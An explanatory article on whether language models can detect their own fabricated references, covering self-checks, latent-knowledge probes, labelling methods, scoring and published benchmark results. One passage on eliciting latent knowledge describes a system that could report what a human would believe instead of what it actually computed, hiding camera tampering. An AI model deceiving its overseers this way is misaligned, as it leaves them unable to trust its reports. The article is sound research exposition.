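# Whether language models know when a reference they generated is fabricated

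## What it means for a model to know a reference is fabricated

When people ask a language model for books and papers on a subject, some of the works it lists may not exist. Suppose a user asks for five titles on a topic in computer science, and the model lists four real books and one that doesn't exist. The user then asks three times who wrote the nonexistent book, each time in a new session so that the model has no record of its earlier answers, and gets three different sets of names.

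In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) asked six models who wrote the works they had cited, using a thousand generated titles for each model. One fabricated title was "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey". One answer named Ran Gelles, Ankur Moitra and Amit Sahai, another named Mark Braverman and three colleagues, and another named Anup Rao and Amir Yehudayoff, who wrote a real book called *Communication Complexity and Applications*. For real works, the models often gave the right authors. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that, in this sense, a model "knows" when it is making a reference up. They put "knows" in quotation marks, and the word needs some explanation.

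The names vary because of how such a model writes. Developers train it on a huge collection of documents to predict the next piece of text, a word or part of a word. To write, the model uses its parameters, the billions of numbers set during training, to compute a probability for every possible next piece. The software then draws one at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling, and the cycle repeats. Sessions give the same name when nearly all the probability is on one, as for the author of a famous textbook, and different names when it is spread over many plausible ones. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's date of birth and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

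References are a convenient test case because anyone can check whether a work exists. Titles stay fixed once printed, publishers want people to find them, and few are general enough to turn up in a search by accident. Agrawal and colleagues compare references to the fruit fly in biology. Fabricated references are also a practical problem. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated 146,932 non-existent citations for 2025 alone. The large machine-learning conferences ICLR and NeurIPS used automated reference checks in 2026, according to *CiteAnchor* (2026).

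### Fabricated, inaccurate and ungrounded

A reference is a bibliographic entry that gives the title, authors, venue and year of a book or paper, and sometimes an identifier. A fabricated reference points to a work that does not exist. If the work exists but the entry gets its details wrong, it is a reference with errors, and *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) treats the two as distinct failures. The two can look much alike. The same paper cites an analysis by Ansari of 100 faulty citations in 53 NeurIPS papers, in which 66% were total fabrications and all had several fields wrong. But a model that gets the year of a real paper wrong may still contain plenty of information about that paper, and would be correct if it then answered that the paper exists.

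A reference is grounded if it matches a work that was plausibly in the model's training data. A grounded claim can still be incorrect. Agrawal and colleagues illustrate this with the claim that people use only 10% of their brains, which is false but widely repeated in writing. Outsiders rarely see the training data, so in practice researchers check whether the referenced work appears on the web or in a catalogue.

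Whether a reference is grounded in the training data does not always match whether the work exists. A paper published after the training cutoff (the date after which the training data contains little or nothing) is real, but a model that guessed its title by luck would have no grounding for it. Agrawal and colleagues found ungrounded but correct titles to be quite rare. An invented title that appears in published bibliographies can also enter the next model's training data and look grounded there. Given Yin's estimate, this is no longer far-fetched. Strictly, then, a model could detect in itself only that a reference lacks grounding. It would have to infer that the work does not exist, though that inference is usually safe.

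### Two accounts of the invented title

On one account, nothing in the model marks the fifth title as invented. The model learned what titles in the field look like and produced a similar one, using the same process that produced the other four.

Kalai and colleagues give this account a mathematical footing. They treat a model fresh from its first stage of training as a judge of its own text: a statement counts as valid if the model assigns it a probability above a certain threshold, and as an error otherwise. They test this judge on an even mixture of valid statements and random errors, and prove that

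generation error rate ≥ 2 × (judging error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here V is the set of valid statements and E is the set of plausible errors, so the ratio is small when plausible errors far outnumber valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, the mismatch between how sure a model is and how often it is right. If a birthday appears nowhere in the training data, the judge can only guess, so the model must often be wrong when it writes such dates.

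The inequality implies that a model that judges badly will make errors in writing, but it does not rule out errors by a model that judges well. So the model may still have information that would single out the invented title and fail to report it, as the rival account holds.

There is some reason to take the rival account seriously for references. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) studied "arbitrary" facts, which can't be worked out from any rule. They proved that a calibrated model must generate false ones at a rate close to the share of such facts that appear exactly once in training. What somebody ate for lunch may well appear only once, but a paper tends to appear many times, in other papers' bibliographies, on researchers' CVs and in indexes. Kalai and Vempala therefore see no statistical reason that a model must invent references. They mention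 limited capacity as another possible cause, because the parameters have to encode a great deal besides titles. A model may therefore fail to retain a title even if it appeared repeatedly in the training data.

Agrawal and colleagues lean towards the rival account for a different reason. They argue that if a model can identify its own inventions, the problem may lie in how it generates text rather than in what it stored during training. This inference is a little hasty. A model that has stored nothing about a title might detect that absence and flag the title as invented, just as a person can be fairly sure of never having heard a name.

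Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, found that a model's internal signals reveal some wrong answers better than others. They sorted errors by whether they came from the model's associations with the subject of the question. A model asked where the obscure Brenda Johnston was born may write "Portland" because it has learned little about her. Asked the same about Barack Obama, it may write "Chicago" because the two names often occur together. Detection was measured by AUC, the chance that a score ranks a random false item as more suspect than a random true one, so 0.5 is guessing. On a Llama model, detectors that use internal signals had an AUC of roughly 0.86 to 0.93 for errors like the Johnston one, but 0.48 to 0.69 for errors like the Obama one. The questions came from a database of simple facts, and the results may differ for bibliographies.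 If the pattern carries over, a title with no basis in real works would be easier to catch than one combined from a well-known author's real books.

Both accounts may then be true, but of different references. Two papers that classify model errors in general suggest the same. *Constructing Benchmarks and Interventions for Combating Hallucinations in LLMs* (2024) separates cases where the model does not know the right answer, where it wavers between several answers, and where it knows the right answer but gives another. Adjusting the model's internals without outside information looks promising only in the last case. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) classifies errors by behaviour. It calls an error a "confabulation" if only further training can remove it, and a "semantic illusion" if the model answers the same or an equivalent question correctly on another occasion.

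### Latent knowledge and self-evaluation

Latent knowledge is information that a model holds and could use but does not express in its answer. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) popularised the term in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, a research organisation. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the system predicts what the security camera will show after any sequence of actions. Some sequences would let a thief take the diamond and leave the camera showing a false picture of it. They reason that the predictor could not foresee that false picture without somehow representing the tampering. In this sense it "knows" about the tampering, although the video it predicts looks fine.

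The system could be trained to answer questions about cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, but Christiano and colleagues point out that two different systems would pass this training. One reports what the predictor has computed, in terms people understand. The other reports what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers differ only when the person would be mistaken. Similarly, a model that answers "yes, this paper exists" may be drawing on memory of the paper, or may be giving the answer a well-read person would guess from its plausible title. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) has since proved that no training strategy in a broad class can guarantee an honest system, even if every evaluation during training is correct. Researchers studying references have one advantage, because they can check a catalogue to see whether such a guess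 is wrong.

Another approach is to ask the model whether its own answer is true. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested this by showing a model a question along with the answer it had proposed, and asking whether the answer was true or false. The paper calls the probability the model assigns to "true" P(True). For the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, answers with a P(True) above 50% were right far more often than its answers in general. However, models tend to overestimate the probability that their own answers are true, and without worked examples in the prompt the scores clustered around 50%. Showing the model five of its own attempts at the question helped, mostly where answers were short. Agrawal and colleagues later drew on this work for their questions about whether a reference exists.

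P(True) concerns a fact about the world, namely whether a given answer is correct. Kadavath and colleagues also wanted a measure that concerned the model itself, so they trained one called P(IK), for "I know". They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and trained the model to predict, from the question alone, how likely it was to answer correctly. On new trivia questions, the largest model reached an AUC of 0.864.

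They recognized that P(IK) might only measure how hard a question is for anyone. To test this, they took two models of equal size but different training data and compared them on questions that only one got right. On the questions only model A got right, A's average P(IK) was 0.463 and B's was 0.409. On those only B got right, B's average was 0.477 and A's was 0.408. These differences show a small amount of self-knowledge.

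Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, used a model's hidden states instead of its answers. Hidden states are the lists of numbers that represent a piece of text at one of the model's layers. The researchers wrote out each yes-or-no question twice, once with each answer, and removed the average difference between the hidden states of the "yes" and "no" versions. Then they searched for a direction in the remaining numbers that gave the two versions probabilities of being true that added up to one and were not close to one half, since only one answer is true. The search did not use the correct answers. The method's accuracy averaged 71.2%, against 67.2% for the models' own answers.

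When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of one model's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the hidden-state method stayed above 80%. The model seems to contain information that it does not express in its answers. But many properties of a text could satisfy the method's constraints, and *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) repeats the criticism that the method may find a feature other than knowledge.

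*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's knowledge of a question, such as who wrote a given book, relative to a method of scoring answers. Every correct answer is paired with every plausible wrong one, and the model's knowledge is the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. Knowledge is hidden if a score computed from the model's internal states does better than any score based on its output probabilities. They tested three models on about 1,700 questions and found an average relative gap of 40% between internal and output-based scores, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the internal score ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in a thousand attempts.

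So a model can encode who wrote a real book and still not output the author's name. Whether it can also detect that no book with a given title exists is a separate question.

### Five claims in one verb

To say that a model knows its reference is fabricated could mean any of the following:

1. The model separates real from fabricated references better than chance.
2. It does so from memory of the works.
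3. It has access to something that an outside judge lacks.
4. The signal exists while the model is writing the reference.
5. The signal could have stopped the writing.

The claims get more ambitious down the list, but a later claim does not always imply the earlier ones. For instance, a signal might be present while the model writes the reference, even if another model could supply that signal just as well.

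Telling fabricated references from real ones better than chance is not enough to show that a model knows which are fabricated. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) trained a small classifier on features of the reference text alone, with no access to a database, and it separated fabricated from verified citations with an AUC of 0.876. Fabricated references evidently look a little different from real ones, so a model that does equally well on its own references may be relying on the same features rather than remembering the literature.

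Memory also doesn't amount to private access, because two models trained on much the same web will remember many of the same books, and either could judge the other's list. Under the standard in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), a model with privileged access to its own state should report on that state better than another model given the same text. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes an apparent success that fails this standard. A model could report the randomness setting used to sample its sentence, but another model could infer the setting equally well from the prompt and the sentence. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) find a private advantage of about 5% on factual questions when they compare only questions on which two models differ in success. Private access doesn't matter to someone who only wants a clean bibliography,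 since a check that works is useful even if another model could have run it, but it matters a good deal to the claim that the model knows something about itself.

A model may be able to recognize a fabricated reference after writing it but not while writing it. Kadavath and colleagues note that language models typically have no explicit way to tell text they wrote from text somebody gave them. A model questioned about its own reference is therefore in much the same position as a reader who can see the whole title. During writing, the title is incomplete. "Introduction to" can continue into the title of a real book or an imaginary one, so there may be no fabrication to detect yet. Even a signal that is present in time may not influence the next word, so showing that it could have stopped the model from writing the reference requires an experiment that changes the signal and observes the output.

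Researchers can look for such signals with three kinds of self-check, a procedure that uses only the model itself, without a search engine or database. The first is to ask the model, either with a direct query ("does this paper exist?") or by requesting a stated confidence, a number or phrase indicating the model's level of certainty. The second is to put an indirect query, such as who wrote the paper, to the model in several separate sessions and compare the answers. The third is to use a probe, a simple classifier trained to pick out a property such as "fabricated" from the model's hidden states. The first two methods need only an ordinary chat window, but they start from a finished reference. A probe requires access to the model's internals, and it is the only one of the three that can detect a signal while the title is still incomplete.

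## Collecting and labelling a model's references, and scoring a self-check

A self-check uses no database, but researchers need one to measure how accurate its verdicts are. They start with a set of references, each labelled by whether the cited work exists. Agrawal and colleagues used about the simplest procedure for this in 2023, and later researchers have mostly used variations of it.

### From topics to labelled titles

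They randomly chose 200 of the 543 specific topics in the ACM Computing Classification System, a standard list of computer science subjects. For each topic, they asked all six models to list five existing references by title only, which gave 1,000 titles per model. They later questioned each model only about the titles it had produced.

To label a title, they searched Bing for it in quotation marks. They labelled the title fabricated if the search returned nothing, and grounded otherwise. The method is cheap, at $75 for 3,000 searches.

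Four computer scientists then labelled 100 of GPT-4's titles by hand. One agreed with the search on all 100, and the other three on 99 each. They were told to accept a title if they found an exact match, or one so close that the difference looked like human error. They settled some borderline cases beforehand. "Theory of Computation: Design and Practise" counted as fabricated, although "Theory of Computation" is a real title, while a title that was only missing "an" from its subtitle counted as grounded. Agrawal and colleagues admit that a yes-or-no label doesn't fit well when a title contains a real one or forms part of one.

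The agreement is a little less impressive than it looks, because the annotators received a Google search link for each title. The agreement shows that a quoted search gives the same result as a person using a search engine, at least in computer science, where nearly every title is on the web.

By these labels, GPT-4 fabricated 46.8% of its titles, ChatGPT 59.6%, and Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, 66.2%. These figures are now out of date, and the rate also depends on the request. Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, asked nine models for lists of 5, 10 or 15 references. A Qwen3 base model got 57.1% of titles right in lists of five but 32.5% in lists of fifteen.

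### Labelling the title or every field

A full reference, unlike a title, can be partly right, so its label depends on how "correct" is defined. Chen and colleagues checked the title, authors, year, venue and identifier separately. When they asked Qwen2.5-32B for fifteen references at a time, it got 40.2% of the titles and 13.1% of the author lists right, and only 8.0% of its references counted as correct overall. The error rate for the same output is therefore about 60% if only titles are checked and 92% under the stricter overall standard.

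Studies differ on which references count as fabricated. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, asked twelve open models questions in law, medicine and science and checked the 40,840 references in their answers. A reference to a real work counted as real even if the year or venue was wrong. A reference that paired a real title with another real work's authors counted as fabricated, because no such work exists. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of references in computing education papers, counted a reference as fabricated only if repeated manual searches failed to find it and it contained demonstrably false details. Missing authors or a missing venue alone did not qualify.

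Whether real works with wrong details count as fabricated can change which check looks best. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, built a test set of 2,526 real and faulty entries for comparing tools and models that check references. When they stopped counting real works with wrong details as fabricated, a different tool came first.

A test of whether a model knows that a work doesn't exist should label each reference by whether the work exists, since a model that gets a real paper's year wrong can still be right that the paper exists. Labelling each field separately is better for testing whether the model can tell which details it got wrong. Agrawal and colleagues avoided this choice by asking only for titles.

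### The model's own references or someone else's

Test sets such as HALLMARK and *CiteAudit* (2026) contain references that the model under test mostly did not write. *CiteAudit* made its 2,500 fabricated entries by altering real ones. It kept an altered entry only if no matching scholarly record could be found, and then had people check it. The advantage of a shared set is that every model is tested on the same references. If each model is tested on references it wrote, a higher score may only mean that its fabrications were easier to spot.

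But altered entries are not much like the ones models write. In HALLMARK, GPT-5.1 caught 84.6% of the entries that Kim and colleagues had made by altering real ones, but only 65.6% of those that a language model had written. GPT-5.1 itself had written most of the model-written entries. A good score on altered entries could therefore overstate how well a model would recognize its own inventions, which is what the claim about self-knowledge concerns.

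### References that no database resolves

Many references match nothing well enough to count as real, yet resemble some record too closely to dismiss. Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, looked up 17,443 generated references in two scholarly databases, Crossref and Semantic Scholar, and scored the best match for each:

score = 0.60 × title + 0.20 × authors + 0.15 × year + 0.05 × venue

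Each term measures similarity from 0 to 1. A reference counted as existing if it scored at least 0.85, fabricated if it scored below 0.60 or matched nothing, and unresolved if it scored in between. Depending on the model and the prompt, 36 to 61% of references were unresolved.

How one counts unresolved references matters more than most differences between models. With a plain prompt, 38.1% of Claude Sonnet's references existed, 15.7% were fabricated and 46.2% were unresolved. Its fabrication rate is 15.7% if the unresolved references count as real, 29% if they are left out, and 62% if they count as fabricated. To see which figure was closest to the truth, Zhao and colleagues searched by hand for a sample of 100 references. Of the 35 unresolved references in the sample, 16 were fabricated, 4 were real and 15 remained undecided. If the same share of Claude Sonnet's unresolved references were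 fabricated, its rate would be about 37%.

A search can miss a real reference because the database doesn't cover it. Academic indexes don't cover American court decisions, so when a case-law database had no match for a legal reference, Naboulsi labelled it unverifiable rather than fabricated. Naboulsi also used a language model with web search to judge doubtful references. In a later round of 6,852 judgements, 188 were "unverifiable", and for about a quarter of those the model's stated reason was that a publisher's site had refused access.

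Leaving out unresolved references may make a self-check look more accurate than it is. Models probably also have poor recall of works that databases cover poorly, so leaving these out would tend to remove the hardest cases. It seems safer to score the check twice, once without the unresolved references and once counting them as fabricated, and to search by hand for a sample of them.

### Errors in the labels

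Naser checked 69,557 references from ten models against three databases and gave each a match score out of 100. References that scored at least 80 counted as verified, and the headline fabrication rates, from 11.4% to 56.8%, count all other references as fabricated. Naser then had another model with web search check 75 references from each of three score bands. Eight of the 75 references that had scored below 65 turned out to be real.

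An error of 8 in 75 would be tolerable, but it applies only to the lowest band. Of the 75 references checked in the band from 65 to 79, 71 were real, and that band held 58.3% of all the references labelled fabricated. Together, these samples suggest that about six in ten of the "fabricated" references were real works, many presumably with errors in the details. The headline rates therefore look too high, although Naser calls them conservative. Lowering the threshold to 65 reduces the rate for the worst model, Claude Haiku 4.5, from 56.8% to 22.8%. Naser also trained the text-only classifier on these labels, so it may have learned to separate tidy references from untidy ones as much as real works from invented ones.

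A reference written to be fictional may turn out to be real. Kim and colleagues had language models write fictional entries and removed those that closely matched a known paper. A later audit of one part of the test set still found 27 real papers among the entries labelled fabricated. Of these, 23 were among the 113 entries that a language model had written.

Wrong labels can shift a self-check's score in either direction. If a check has a true AUC of 0.90, but 8 in every 75 references labelled fabricated are real works that it scores like any other real work, its measured AUC drops to about 0.86, because it can do no better than chance on those 8. But mislabelled works tend to be obscure, and the check may also rate them as likely fabricated. Its errors then match the errors in the labels, which raises the measured AUC.

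Adding a judge with web search helps, but the judge needs testing too. Naboulsi's database lookup agreed with hand-assigned labels on 46% of 50 references, and adding the judge raised agreement to 96%. However, 88% of those references were real, so calling every reference real would have scored 88%. On a second sample of 150, chosen to include more fabrications, the combined method scored 72%, compared with 55% for calling every reference real. One person labelled both samples.

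The judge's labelling also changed during the work. It labelled 37% of the first 16,500 references as fabricated and 49% of the next 7,500, although the mix of references had hardly changed. The share then stayed near 50% to the end. Naboulsi could not establish why it had risen. Anyone who has two models' references judged months apart could mistake such a drift for a difference between the models.

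### Keeping topics apart

Unlike asking a model questions, using a probe requires training on labelled examples, which must not overlap with the examples that test it. Chen and colleagues asked for references on each of 50 topics in 24 ways, combining eight citation styles with three list lengths, so a well-known paper could easily appear in many of the lists. If some copies were used for training and others for testing, a probe could score well by recognizing that paper, without having learned anything about fabrication in general. Chen and colleagues therefore assigned each topic entirely to training or to testing, with 80% for training.

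Overlap is easy to miss. In HALLMARK's hidden test set, 109 of the 244 faulty entries are altered versions of papers that are cited correctly in the public part. Separating topics doesn't remove all overlap, since the same textbook may come up under both "planning" and "search". Checks without training also need separate topics if they use a cut-off score, which researchers should choose on one group of topics and test on another.

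### Turning verdicts into scores

Suppose five of ten references are fabricated, and a check gives each of the ten a suspicion score between 0 and 1. A higher score means the reference is more likely to be fabricated.

| Suspicion score | Label |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | fabricated |
| 0.8 | fabricated |
| 0.7 | real |
| 0.6 | fabricated |
| 0.4 | fabricated |
| 0.3 | real |
| 0.2 | fabricated |
| 0.1 | real |
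| 0.1 | real |
| 0.1 | real |

To find the AUC, we pair every fabricated reference with every real one, which gives 25 pairs. The fabricated reference has the higher score in 21 of them, so the AUC is 21/25, or 0.84. (A tie would count as half.) AUC is convenient for comparing checks because it doesn't require a cut-off. But anyone who uses a check needs a cut-off to decide which references to reject.

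With a cut-off of 0.5, the check flags the top four references. These include three of the five fabricated ones, so the detection rate (the share of fabricated references flagged) is 60%. They also include one of the five real ones, so the false-positive rate is 20%. Lowering the cut-off to 0.25 raises the detection rate to 80% and the false-positive rate to 40%. Plotting the detection rate against the false-positive rate for every possible cut-off gives a curve, and the AUC is the area under that curve.

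Someone who wants a clean reading list will care more about the references the check keeps. At 0.5 it keeps six, two of them fabricated, so the false discovery rate is 33%. The "discoveries" here are the references the check accepts as real. A stricter cut-off can lower this rate, but it can also reject more real references. At 0.15 the check keeps only three references, all real, and rejects two real ones. For this reason, Agrawal and colleagues plot the false discovery rate against the share of references kept.

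Calibration error measures whether the scores can be read as probabilities. To calculate it, we group the references by score and compare each group's average score with the share that is fabricated. The four references above 0.5 have an average score of 0.75, and three of the four are fabricated, so the gap is zero. The other six average 0.20, but a third of them are fabricated, so the gap is 0.13. Weighting each gap by the size of its group gives an error of 0.08. Kim and colleagues make a similar comparison between a model's confidence in its verdicts and their accuracy, using ten groups. They call an error below 0.05 excellent and one above 0.2 unreliable.

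A check can rank references well and still be badly calibrated. If every score in the table were halved, the order would be the same and the AUC would still be 0.84. But the average score would be 0.21 while half the references are fabricated, so the calibration error would be 0.29.

### The same check at two base rates

The detection rate is measured only on fabricated references and the false-positive rate only on real ones, so neither depends on how common fabrication is, though the user's experience does. Suppose a check with a detection rate of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.15 is run on 1,000 references.

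| | 46.8% fabricated | 2% fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated references flagged | 421 of 468 | 18 of 20 |
| Real references flagged | 80 of 532 | 147 of 980 |
| Share of flags that are right | 84% | 11% |
| Share of kept references that are fabricated | 9% | 0.2% |

If D is the detection rate, F the false-positive rate and p the share of references that are fabricated, then

share of flags that are right = D × p / (D × p + F × (1 − p))

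When p is small, most references are real, so even a modest F produces more false alarms than there are fabrications. At a base rate of 2%, this check would need a false-positive rate of about 1.8% for half its flags to be right. Claude Opus 4.7 came close to this example on part of HALLMARK, with a detection rate of 0.906 and a false-positive rate of 0.154. Kim and colleagues calculate that 10.7% of its flags would be right at a base rate of 2%.

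The 46.8% column shows what GPT-4's titles would have looked like as the model generated them. Filtering such a list reduces the share of fabricated references from nearly half to 9%. The user also loses 80 real references, but this hardly matters if the model can generate more.

Submitted papers are closer to the 2% column, because most authors cite works they have actually found. Kim and colleagues use 2% as a realistic figure for a conference, but it may well be too high. Ansari's *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyses the 100 fabricated references that a detection company found in 4,841 NeurIPS papers. At fifty references per paper, that is about 0.04% of references, and only one flag in 400 would be right. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) summarises an audit of biomedical papers that identified a fabricated reference in one paper in 2,828 in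 2023 and one in 277 in early 2026. The rate is rising quickly but is still low. A false alarm also does more harm here, because a flag in effect accuses a named author and somebody has to investigate it.

The false-positive rate may not carry over from a model's own references to those in submitted papers. Models tend to cite famous works. In Naser's data, the median verified reference had between 359 and about 1,130 citations, depending on the model, while the median paper in those fields has 50 to 100. Authors also cite obscure and recent papers, which a model is less likely to recognize. Kim and colleagues saw GPT-5.1's false-positive rate rise from 41% to 76% on papers from 2024 and 2025. A self-check that performs well on a model's own references could therefore do much worse on a submitted bibliography, even if the base rate of fabrication were the same.

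## Asking the model whether the reference exists

The simplest self-check, and probably the one most people would try first, is to ask the model whether the reference exists. How well this works depends on the model, the wording of the question, and which references the model has to judge. The last two matter so much that two tests published in 2026 reached nearly opposite results with some of the same models.

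### Three versions of the question

In 2023, Agrawal and colleagues tried three ways of asking a model whether a reference exists. The first is that question alone. The second adds that a language model or an assistant produced the reference. The third also includes other references for comparison, an idea from Kadavath and colleagues. Agrawal and colleagues added this context because some chatbots lean strongly towards one answer when asked a question without it.

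A single "yes" doesn't show how sure the model is, so the researchers asked each question ten times with random sampling and scored the title by the share of answers that contained "yes". Seven such answers gave a score of 0.7. Every other answer, even an empty one, counted as "no". The score estimates the probability that the model would answer "yes", but it is coarse because ten answers allow only eleven different scores. If a model answers "yes" all ten times to both a real title and a fabricated one, the check can't separate them.

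The bare question worked best for GPT-4, with an AUC of 0.887. Direct queries worked less well for ChatGPT and Llama 2 70B. No check worked well for the two smaller Llama models, though the second version worked best. Perhaps a weak model answers "no" more readily when the prompt mentions that a machine wrote the reference. All of these models are now obsolete, but in this test, unlike the newer ones, each model judged titles that it had produced itself when asked for real ones.

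The direct questions tended to fail on plausible titles, such as "a survey of X" where no such survey exists. In an illustration from Agrawal and colleagues, the model answers "yes" each time it is asked whether the invented "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey" exists. Most active topics have surveys, so someone who didn't recognize the title might well guess the same.

The best-known example of asking a model directly comes from Mata v. Avianca, a New York lawsuit in which a lawyer asked ChatGPT whether a case it had supplied was real. ChatGPT answered that it was, and that the others were in legal databases. Several of the cases did not exist, and in 2023 the judge sanctioned two lawyers over the brief that cited them. Agrawal and colleagues mention the incident as an example of the harm fabricated references can do.

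Newer models don't always lean towards "yes". In *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?*, Alrajeh (2026) asked three models whether a given article of a data-protection law covered a given matter. The models said yes 57.7% of the time when the article was the right one, and 19.2% when Alrajeh had deliberately named a wrong one. They were somewhat better at rejecting wrong pairings than at confirming right ones.

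### Two tests with opposite results

*GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 100 references, half valid and half invalid, from its audit of 56,381 papers at machine-learning and security conferences. The models saw one reference at a time and judged whether it was real. Their average accuracy was 38%.

On average, the models recognized 30% of the valid references and 46% of the invalid ones. If every answer was a usable verdict, they accepted invalid references more often (54%) than valid ones. Guessing at random, or giving the same answer every time, would have got half of the references right. Only Baidu's ERNIE did better, getting 56% right by rejecting 94 of the 100 references. Xu and colleagues conclude that models cannot reliably verify citations.

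Kim and colleagues got quite different results with HALLMARK, which contains 1,036 valid entries and 1,490 faulty ones. Nearly all the valid entries are papers from five machine-learning conferences between 2021 and 2023. The faulty entries fall into 14 types of fault. A single lookup is enough to detect some faults, such as a conference that doesn't exist, but others, such as a title that differs from a real one by a word or two, require comparing several sources.

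For the test without tools, each model judged an entry in a single answer. The prompt told it to consider whether the title matched known work by the authors, whether the authors were real researchers in the field, and whether the venue, year and identifier made sense. It then described all 14 types of fault and asked for a verdict, with "uncertain" allowed, and a confidence between 0 and 1. On the 1,119 entries of the main public set, the results included these:

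| Model | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | 16.1% | 75.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6% | 15.4% | 75.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 61.4% | 14.6% | 46.8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% | 42.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | 42.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% | 20.9 |

The last column roughly measures how well a model separates faulty entries from valid ones, because a model that flags entries at random scores zero however many it flags. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored equally well, but GPT-5.1 flags entries more readily, so it catches far more faults and also rejects about two in five real papers. DeepSeek-V3.2 has nearly the same detection rate as the Claude models, but only because it flags most entries. Some small models flag almost every entry. Qwen3-14B, for example, flagged 99.0% of the faulty entries and 97.9%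 of the valid ones.

Two models took both tests, so differences between models can't fully explain the different results. In the test by Xu and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 24% of the invalid references and failed to accept 60% of the valid ones. In HALLMARK, it caught 47.6% and failed to accept 5.0%. Llama 4 Maverick caught 32% and failed to accept 62% in the first test, and caught 61.4% and failed to accept 14.6% in HALLMARK.

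### How a model can do worse than a coin

Xu and colleagues asked the models whether the title, authors, year and venue were all accurate. This strict standard could explain why the models accepted so few valid references. For example, a model might reject a reference to a real paper because it gives the year of the conference and the model learned the year of the preprint. But a strict standard should also lead a model to reject more of the invalid references, so it doesn't explain why the models accepted more of those.

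Unreadable answers could also lower the score if they counted as errors, but they are very unlikely to be the main reason it is low. In a separate experiment, where the same models had to generate references, about 9% of their outputs did not follow the required format. Claude Sonnet 4 followed it every time, yet it scored lowest as a judge, at 27%.

The choice of references seems a better explanation. Xu and colleagues ran software over 2.2 million references to find invalid ones, then checked by hand the 2,530 that it could not match. Of these, 739 were invalid, while 1,301 turned out to be valid after a long manual search. If the 50 valid references in the test came from those 1,301, they were real works that an ordinary search misses. The invalid references, however, could look quite familiar. One garbled title for a well-known paper on AugMix, a method for making image classifiers more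 robust, appeared in 16 of the audited papers and has 220 citations on Google Scholar. A model that judges references by how often it has seen them would get both kinds wrong.

The ranking of the models fits this explanation. The four best judges were ERNIE, Hunyuan, Seed and Phi-4, but 72% to 95% of the references they generated were invalid, compared with 22% for Claude Sonnet 4, the worst judge. If the test measured knowledge of the literature, the models that generated fewer invalid references would probably have judged better. But when the invalid references are the familiar ones, knowing more papers gives a model more chances to be misled.

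Xu and colleagues had also switched on web search and step-by-step reasoning, so this was not a pure self-check. Search may have made the results worse. When Kim and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a tool for looking up references in databases, its false-positive rate rose from 12.7% to 43.1%. They found that models with such tools tend to flag an entry as soon as one lookup returns nothing, although every database has gaps. A search may miss an obscure real paper yet find several results for a garbled reference that other authors have copied.

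*CiteAudit* gives another reason not to rely too heavily on one test set. It tested the same models on two collections of references, one that mixed the altered entries described earlier with unaltered ones, and one from real manuscripts with naturally occurring errors. GPT-5.2 flagged none of the 3,586 real references in the first collection but 48% of the 2,889 real references in the second. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate fell from 94% to 26%, while Gemini 3 Pro's was 14% in both.

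Messier formatting in real manuscripts might explain why GPT-5.2 did worse, but then Claude should have done worse too. The results from the two collections also don't show how much the models relied on memory. When the researchers watched some models in their web interfaces, the models did not reliably search even when told to.

### Invented references and altered ones

HALLMARK's headline figures mostly describe altered references. Of the 606 faulty entries in the main public set, Kim and colleagues made 410 by changing real entries, such as by giving a paper another paper's authors. They built 60 from templates, attaching made-up details to a real identifier or combining plausible fields. Another 46 came from published papers, and language models wrote the remaining 90.

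GPT-5.1 caught all 60 of the template entries and 89.1% of those from published papers. It did worst on the model-written entries, most of which it had written itself, catching 66%. Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.2 also did worst on these entries, catching 73% and 72%, though both flag more real papers than GPT-5.1 does. GPT-5.1's low score therefore doesn't show that a model is especially bad at detecting its own fabrications. Kim and colleagues think these entries are harder because a model writes them to look like real citations and they lack the traces that an alteration leaves.

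GPT-5.1 wrote these references because the prompt asked for fictional ones, and inventing a paper on request may differ from inventing one when asked to review the literature. To test references of the second kind, Kim and colleagues used a 2023 collection from Walters and Wilder, who had asked ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) to write 84 short literature reviews on 42 topics across the humanities and sciences. Walters and Wilder checked all 636 references by hand and found that 55% of those from GPT-3.5 and 18% of those from GPT-4 were fabricated.

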